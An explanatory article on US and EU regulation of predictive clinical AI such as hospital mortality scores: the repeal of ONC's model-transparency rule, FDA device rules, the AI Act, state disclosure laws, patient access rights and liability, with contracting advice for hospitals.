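The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for health record software. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC's HTI-1 rule (ONC, 2024) added a transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified record software. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls it the first federal requirement of this kind.

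From January 2025, a vendor had to show users 31 facts, called "source attributes", about each predictive tool it supplied. The attributes covered who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed and how the vendor would monitor it, according to *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) on the commentary site Nonalgorithmic. Vendors also had to manage the tools' risks.

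The rule applied to products like the End of Life Care Index, which comes with Epic's record software, but it did not require the same disclosures for models that hospitals built themselves. It also required disclosure rather than testing. If a vendor had never tested a tool on outside data, the vendor could list that information as unavailable.

### Why the government dropped the requirement

ONC proposed removing the requirement in the Federal Register (2025), less than a year after it took effect. Vendors had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at the information, or that it had led a hospital to drop a poor algorithm. ONC had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models alone, but now believed that such benefits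 were not appearing. Vendors also complained that technology companies outside the programme sold similar tools without having to meet the requirement. ONC also cited a January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

The lack of evidence is less significant than it seems, because researchers had less than a year to study the rule and publish results. The report about clinicians came from the vendors' trade association, whose members paid for compliance. The point about administrators is stronger, since supporters of the rule say hospital committees are the main readers.

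California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, objected in a letter (California Department of Justice, 2026). His office had begun an inquiry in 2022 into how hospitals used commercial decision tools. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased and could not see how it worked. Some had removed race from the data without checking whether that reduced bias. Bonta argued that if the cards were hard to use, ONC should improve them. He added that an executive order does not excuse an agency from justifying its rules.

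Bonta's inquiry is evidence that hospitals needed information, but it began before the 31 facts existed, so it can't show that those facts met the need. His letter also cites a Coalition for Health AI survey in which about 90% of respondents rated transparency as important, but the respondents were members of a group that promotes model cards. Thirty-six health systems had adopted the coalition's card, which suggests demand but also lets ONC argue that cards can spread without a federal rule.

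ONC finalised the change on 26 October 2026 in its HTI-5 rule. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) says that lighter requirements will leave developers more time for hospitals' specific needs and make it easier for new companies to compete. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments opposed removing the label. ONC replied that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for nondiscrimination law.

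The same rule kept all 13 privacy and security requirements that ONC had also planned to remove. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investor newsletter, reports that small and rural providers had been the most worried about losing them, because they have the least power to negotiate such features into a contract. The same argument applies to model cards, because a rural hospital lacks the bargaining power to make a large vendor reveal its training data.

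### What changes for a hospital with a vendor's mortality score

After 28 December, the vendor will no longer have to show the 31 facts or keep them up to date, though it still can, and hospitals can keep using the score. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that federal certification will also stop covering whether the vendor watches for "model drift", a loss of accuracy as patients and treatments change.

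A hospital that already uses a vendor's score should save a copy of the facts, with the model's version number, before that date. It will need the vendor's figures if its own results are worse, as Stanford's were when it tested Epic's index in its cancer clinics. It will also need to do its own monitoring.

Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals record how often staff overrule a tool. It gives an example from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, but the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Nobody could have found that difference from the final decisions alone. For a mortality alert, a similar record would include the score, the clinician's own view and what the clinician then offered the patient.

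### When the software is a medical device

ONC's reliance on the FDA leaves a gap, because many of the tools in medical records are not medical devices under US law. In 2016, Congress exempted decision support software that meets four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), updated in January, explains how the agency interprets them. In plain terms, the software must

- not analyse medical images, or signals from tests and monitors
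- display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's record
- support a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition
- let the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A mortality score based on age, diagnoses and routine blood results should pass the first two tests, while a model that analyzes heart tracings would fail the first. Whether the score passes the third test is less clear, because that test doesn't mention prognosis. The general definition of a device doesn't mention it either, so a vendor could argue that a score used only to prompt a conversation is not a device at all. That argument is much weaker for a score sold as a guide to chemotherapy.

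The fourth condition gives vendors some reason to keep explaining their models. If a deep neural network outputs only a risk estimate of 40%, a doctor can't review the basis for it. A list of contributing factors helps, but the doctor also needs to know how the developers built and tested the model.

According to McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*, the FDA now reads the third condition less strictly than it did in its 2022 guidance. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) adds that the agency will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional. This could include tools that recommend one course of action, such as a referral to palliative care.

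The exemption covers only software for health professionals, not software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers. According to the FDA's guidance, the agency's other digital health policies still apply to patient and caregiver software if it meets the definition of a device. The same calculation could therefore be exempt when an oncologist uses it and regulated when a company offers it to the patient's daughter. The difference is reasonable because she is less able to judge whether the estimate is sound. A shared display, like the one Sloss and colleagues tested with patients and caregivers, could be exempt or not, depending on whom the vendor intends it for.

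Software that counts as a medical device may still be sold without FDA review, because the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for many low-risk products. Whether a general chatbot counts as a device depends largely on what its developer intends it to do, and a person who asks it about their own survival can't tell that from the answer.

### The European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation lists "prediction" and "prognosis" among the medical purposes that make software a device, so a survival model for individual patients is more clearly covered than in the United States. If the software informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, an independent body normally has to assess it before sale. The strictest class is for software whose errors could lead to decisions that cause death or irreversible harm. A hospital that builds a model for its own use can avoid many of these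 requirements if, among other conditions, no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

The EU's AI Act classes an AI medical device as high-risk if it needs an independent assessment. The developer must manage the system's risks, document its training data, keep logs and tell users how accurate it is. The hospital must assign trained people to oversee it. These duties cover most of the 31 facts listed in HTI-1 and add requirements for how the model works in practice.

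Hospitals will have to wait for them, however, because an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the deadlines. The new date for AI in medical devices is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cobalt. For stand-alone high-risk systems, it is 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to the National Law Review. These include systems for emergency triage and those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services.

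The EU may also reduce the duties for devices before 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a new mechanism for limiting AI Act requirements that overlap with other product laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that a separate European Commission proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

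Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the part AI played in certain decisions that seriously affect them, but only when the system belongs to the stand-alone group. A patient whom a hospital sends to the back of an emergency queue because of a triage score could use this right, but a patient whose oncologist advises against chemotherapy after seeing a score from a medical device generally could not, although the second decision may matter more. The Act's duty to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system also covers only the stand-alone group.

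European data protection law also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions that software makes without real human involvement, if the effects are serious. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By analogy, a hospital whose staff almost always followed a mortality score might have to explain the score, even though most hospitals would say that a clinician makes the decision. How far the ruling extends to medicine is uncertain.

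Data protection law also gives patients a right to a copy of their personal data, which would normally include the score itself.

### State laws on telling patients

No general federal law in the United States requires clinicians to tell patients about AI. The table shows how laws in three states might apply to a conventional mortality score.

| Law | In force from | Main duty | Does it cover a mortality score? |
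|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, SB 149 | 1 May 2024, narrowed in 2025 | People in licensed occupations must disclose generative AI in high-risk interactions | No, because the patient doesn't interact with generative AI |
| California, AB 3030 | 1 January 2025 | Providers must label messages about a patient's health that generative AI has written, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them | Only if generative AI writes to the patient about the score |
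| Texas, SB 1188 | 1 September 2025 | Practitioners must tell patients if they use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations on treatment based on the record | Probably, if the score informs a treatment recommendation |
| Texas, HB 149 | 1 January 2026 | Providers must disclose AI used in relation to a health service or treatment | Arguably |

The 2026 Texas law comes closest to a general duty to disclose. The provider must notify the patient or the patient's personal representative by the day the service or treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. But the notice must say that the person is "interacting with" an AI system, which hardly describes a score that software calculates in the background. A cautious Texas hospital would mention the score in its admission notice anyway. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a patient who never received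 the notice can't sue under it.

None of these laws requires the clinician to reveal the estimate itself, but a patient can ask for it under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). This federal privacy law gives patients access to records that a provider uses to make decisions about them, and a score that prompts a referral probably qualifies. A provider can refuse if a professional judges that access is likely to endanger someone's life or physical safety, but the risk of upsetting the patient is not enough. HTI-5 left in place separate rules against blocking access to electronic records. A hospital can therefore ask patients whether they want to see the score, but should not expect to keep it from those who do.

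A surrogate with legal authority to make health decisions generally has the same right of access as the patient. HIPAA allows but doesn't require clinicians to share information with other caregivers if it is relevant to the caregiver's role and the patient agrees or doesn't object.

### Where no specific rule applies

Nondiscrimination law applies whether or not the software is a medical device. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by health providers that receive federal funds. Its regulations require them to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. Almost every mortality score uses age, and many use sex, so these duties will usually apply.

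Bonta argues that providers will find it harder to comply once vendors no longer have to list a model's inputs. Even a complete list would not reveal every problem, because a model can underestimate one group's risk without using race as an input. The hospital would have to compare predicted and actual deaths in each group to detect this.

State law can go further. The California Department of Justice says it may be illegal there to use AI to weigh the costs and benefits of treatment for disabled patients in a way that relies on stereotypes and undervalues their lives. It says it may also be illegal to use AI to decide who gets care based on past insurance claims, if this denies services to people who had poor access to care before. A hospital could do either of these things even with an accurate survival model.

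Malpractice liability usually depends on whether a clinician gave reasonably competent care. Whether the clinician followed a survival score does not settle this on its own. For families, proving that a mistake changed the outcome is harder than proving the mistake itself.

Suppose a man has a 34% chance of living six months with chemotherapy and a 5% chance without it. His doctor takes a "low chance of survival" label to mean that treatment won't help and never offers it, and he dies within six months. Of 100 patients like him, 95 would die in that time without chemotherapy, and 29 of those 95 would have lived with it, assuming that it shortens nobody's life. The chance that it would have kept him alive for six months is therefore about 31%. That isn't enough for the many courts that require proof that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Some states allow claims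 for a lost chance of survival, so his family might recover something. In states that don't, the law offers the least protection to patients with a poor prognosis, the people a survival model is meant to identify.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may make it easier to sue the software company. It applies to products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

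In the United States, a hospital's best chance to obtain this information is before it signs the contract. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 facts in the purchase agreement and again after every update. A hospital should also ask for the right to test the score on its own patients and publish the results, and for a ban on passing the score to insurers. The contract can also settle who pays for errors. If it makes the hospital responsible for all clinical use, the hospital could have to pay for harm caused when the vendor's software fills in a missing blood result without telling anyone. Small hospitals may get better terms by negotiating as a group.
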